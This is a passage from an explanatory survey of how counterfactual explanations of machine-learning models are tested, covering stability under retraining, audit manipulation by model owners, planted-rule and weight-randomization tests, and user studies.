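CROCE's strictest setting produces counterfactuals 81% farther from the input than PPCEF's. A setting of 0.7 achieves about 85% of the gain in agreement with 28% of the extra distance. RobX does nearly as well as the strictest CROCE at a similar distance, so on this network CROCE's advantage lies mainly in its less strict settings, which produce closer counterfactuals.

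The problem is worse for logistic regression, which classifies a record by a weighted sum of its features. On HELOC, only 42% of the retrained models still gave PPCEF's counterfactuals the intended outcome, so an applicant who followed such advice would have had less than an even chance of approval after retraining.

All the retrained models learned from the same kind of data as the original. Kostrzewa and colleagues acknowledge that CROCE may fail if the real model changes in a way its 40 models don't cover. Such a change could easily occur when a bank retrains its model after a recession.

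### Whether an explanation should survive retraining

It isn't obvious that explanations should be this stable. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) raises the question of whether they should stay the same after slight changes or vary to reflect them, and acknowledges that some applications need explanations that vary.

The case against stability is that an explanation of a refusal should describe the model that produced it. If that model's income threshold for our applicant was $50,000, but the bank tells her $53,400 because a future model might require it, she gets a false idea of how close she came. Stability is even more objectionable to an auditor. If retraining stops a model from using race, the explanations should change, and a method designed to keep them the same could hide both the old fault and the repair.

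The argument for stability is that people need time to act on explanations. Our applicant may spend a year getting a better-paid job, only to find that the bank has moved the boundary for reasons unrelated to her. Jiang and colleagues mention models that change because other people have asked for their data to be deleted.

Both arguments are right, because the bank is making two different statements. "We would have approved you at $50,000" describes a past decision and should be as accurate as possible about the old model. "You will probably be approved at $53,400" is a forecast about models that may not exist yet. The bank can give her both figures and label them. It could also promise to honour the $50,000 figure for a year, so that it bears the risk of retraining instead of the applicant. But that promise might not help her if the new model refuses her because people in her position have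 started to default.

### A model built to pass an audit

A model's owner can also exploit instability. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) imagined an auditor who checks a model for discrimination by comparing how far people in two groups have to move to get a better decision. The auditor uses a small-step search like that of Wachter and colleagues, so the measured distance can depend on where the search starts.

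They trained networks to exploit this, learning a small fixed change to the input, δ, along with each network. When the search started from unaltered records, it found counterfactuals about equally far away for both groups, so the network looked fair. When the owner added δ to the records of the favoured group, the search found much closer counterfactuals for that group. In one illustration, δ changed a man's age by half a year.

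One network predicted whether an American community had violent crime, and the search used 99 features. For communities that the network classed as high-risk, the average distance to a low-risk classification was 35.7 if the residents were mostly black and 35.3 otherwise. With δ added, the distance for the second group fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of what the auditor saw. The network was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one. Across two datasets and four search methods, adding δ shortened the distance for the favoured group by a factor of 1.8 to 20.1.

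The auditor's counterfactual inputs were valid but not minimal, so running the model on them would not have exposed the trick. An exact search would have exposed it, but can take too long on a neural network. Slack and colleagues had some success with a simpler defence, which was to start the search from a randomly shifted copy of the record. This cut the advantage on the crime data to 1.2 times, and the manipulated network's accuracy dropped to 75%. The attack requires the owner to know which search the auditor will use, which is realistic if regulators publish their tests.

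### Planting a rule for the explanation to find

An explanation can be perfectly stable and still be wrong. Checking whether it is correct requires knowing what determined the output, and for most trained models nobody knows. To get around this, researchers plant a feature in the training data that reveals the correct answer, train a model on that data, and check whether the explanation identifies the feature. Bender and colleagues did this by adding jets of water to pictures of fireboats. For heat maps, the usual score is the overlap between the highlighted region and the planted one.

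Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the test assumes a model with high accuracy has learned the planted rule, when it may have learned something else. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and all the horses on sand, so we expect the network to tell them apart by the background. If an explanation cites the animal's horns, we might mark it wrong even though the network did learn to recognise horns. Before rejecting the explanation, we should run the network on photographs of cows on sand to check whether it relies on the background.

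Writing the rule directly into a program removes this doubt, as in our examples of the bank and the network that adds digits. But a rule that somebody can write down is usually simpler than what a large network learns. A method that passes can find a rule of that kind in a model that uses it. Finding a planted patch of grass is only weak evidence that the method could find a pattern spread thinly over thousands of pixels.

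Researchers have often tested language models' explanations by planting hints in the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) considers this too narrow and introduces CHIVE, an automated system that looks for causes nobody planted. CHIVE collects a model's responses to many prompts, picks out unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompts to find what causes it. It produced thousands of explanations with varied causes from real users' conversations. These make more realistic test cases than planted hints, but the correct answers are less certain because they depend on which edits the system tried. The explanations also cover only the model's behaviour, not how it computes its response.

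### Replacing the parameters with random numbers

An explainer could pass a planted-rule test without using any information about the model. Suppose the planted feature is a bright square on a plain background. A program that traces an image's edges would outline the square and get a high score, whatever network it was meant to explain.

A weight-randomization test checks whether an explanation depends on what a network has learned. Researchers replace the network's trained parameters, or weights, with random numbers and produce the explanation again. The random network has learned nothing, so if the explanation looks the same, it can't have depended on that learning. Julius Adebayo and colleagues made the test well known in 2018, when they found that some popular heat-map methods gave much the same picture with random weights as with trained ones.

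The test can also show when the realism of a counterfactual picture comes from the generator rather than the classifier. If an autoencoder-based search turns a cow into an equally realistic horse whether the classifier is trained or has random weights, the picture is not evidence that the trained classifier has learned what horses look like. Sutter and colleagues made a similar comparison inside networks and found that flexible maps could match an algorithm to untrained language models.

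Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way, which would also be true of a method that always named the least important feature. Some methods are almost certain to pass. The search of Wachter and colleagues runs the model at every step, so new weights will normally give a new result. A language model with random weights writes gibberish, so its explanation of its own behaviour will change too.

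### Ratings by people

Researchers were slow to test whether counterfactual explanations help people. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) reviewed 100 methods and found that researchers had tested only 21 on users and had compared only 7 with a rival method in a user study. The other claims about what people find helpful relied on intuition or calculated scores such as distance.

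In experiments described by Keane and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to explanations that changed two or three features than to those that changed one, although most methods try to change as few as possible. Distance is also a doubtful measure of how good an explanation is. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, studied 41 people in realistic credit scenarios and concluded that the effort a change takes should be defined for each person, since an applicant and a model's designer may disagree about it.

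*Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) introduced CounterEval, the largest set of ratings covered here. In it, 206 people rated 30 explanations. According to one, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education would have to get a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Overall satisfaction averaged 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 6.

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) excluded 10 careless raters and found that satisfaction was most strongly associated with feasibility (whether a person could make the suggested change) and trust (whether the rater believed the change would work). A rating one point higher on either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction when the other ratings stayed the same. Ratings of most of the seven qualities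 rose and fell together, which suggests that people base all their scores on one general impression.

The raters read a short description and could not check whether the change would affect the model's output, so their trust ratings measure how plausible the description sounded. The misleading counterfactuals in the experiment by Slack and colleagues might have scored well.

### Whether people predict or decide better

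A stricter approach is to give people a task, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes two. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, which is closer to what our applicant needs, the person changes an input so that the model would give a different output.

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of a model. One group got no explanations, a second got importance scores, a third got ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single value for each feature, and a fourth got interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values. All participants went through three stages.

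| Task | Result compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Estimate the true price, given the model's price and any explanation | Only interval counterfactuals reduced errors significantly |
| Estimate the true price and the model's price, given only the house's features | No significant difference for any group |
| Choose whether to rely on the model or on oneself | Only the interval group relied on the model significantly more, and only when it could see all the features |

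Röber and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the types of explanation, so their conclusion that interval explanations are clearly superior is too strong. The effect of ordinary counterfactuals narrowly missed significance in the first task (p = 0.079), so they may help a little.

The results also don't show that people understood the model better. Participants generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the model, so those who moved their estimates towards the model's price would tend to do better in the first task, whether or not they had learned anything from the explanation. No explanation helped in the second task, which tests understanding more directly. Greater reliance was useful in this experiment because the model was good, and with a worse model the same explanations might have done harm.

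Baer and colleagues tested whether more correct explanations helped 200 people predict an AI's answers. The explanations were highlighted stretches of a graph rather than counterfactuals. The researchers invented the rule a simulated AI used to sort the graphs into two classes, so they could control how much of the highlighting fell in the right place. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

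Predictions were worse when the highlighting was 70% correct than when it was fully correct, but lowering its correctness to 55% made no further difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A small gain on a technical measure of correctness may therefore make no difference to users, though this might not hold for counterfactuals.

Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, so asking users whether they understand is least reliable when the explanations are bad.

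### What each test can miss

A method can do well on one of the tests below and fail another. Several of these tests come from work on realism, text, network activations and language models' own explanations.

| Test | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the counterfactual input (validity) | The output doesn't change as claimed | A much nearer input would also have worked |
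| Search for a nearer valid input (minimality) | The change is larger than necessary | The change is an adversarial example that means nothing to people |
| Compare with real data (realism) | Nobody could have such a record | The model has a fault that only unrealistic inputs reveal |
| Explain nearly identical inputs | Similar people get very different advice | The advice is consistently wrong |
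| Check against retrained or equally accurate models | A small update makes the advice useless | The data change more than the test allowed for |
| Plant a rule | The method overlooks a rule that the model uses | The method looks only at the data, or fails on subtler rules |
| Randomize the weights | The explanation ignores what the model learned | The explanation depends on the weights but is wrong |
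| CEBaB and LIBERTy (pairs of texts that differ in one concept) | The estimated effect of a concept is wrong | The method fails on texts unlike those in the benchmark |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (swapped activations) | The proposed variable doesn't control the output | The swap itself creates the control |
| Simulatability gain (predictions with and without the explanation) | The explanation doesn't help a predictor | A good average hides explanations that mislead |
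| Ask people for ratings | People find the advice unrealistic or hard to believe | The explanation is convincing but false |
| Have people predict the model's output | People can't apply what they read | People predict well but have the wrong rule in mind |
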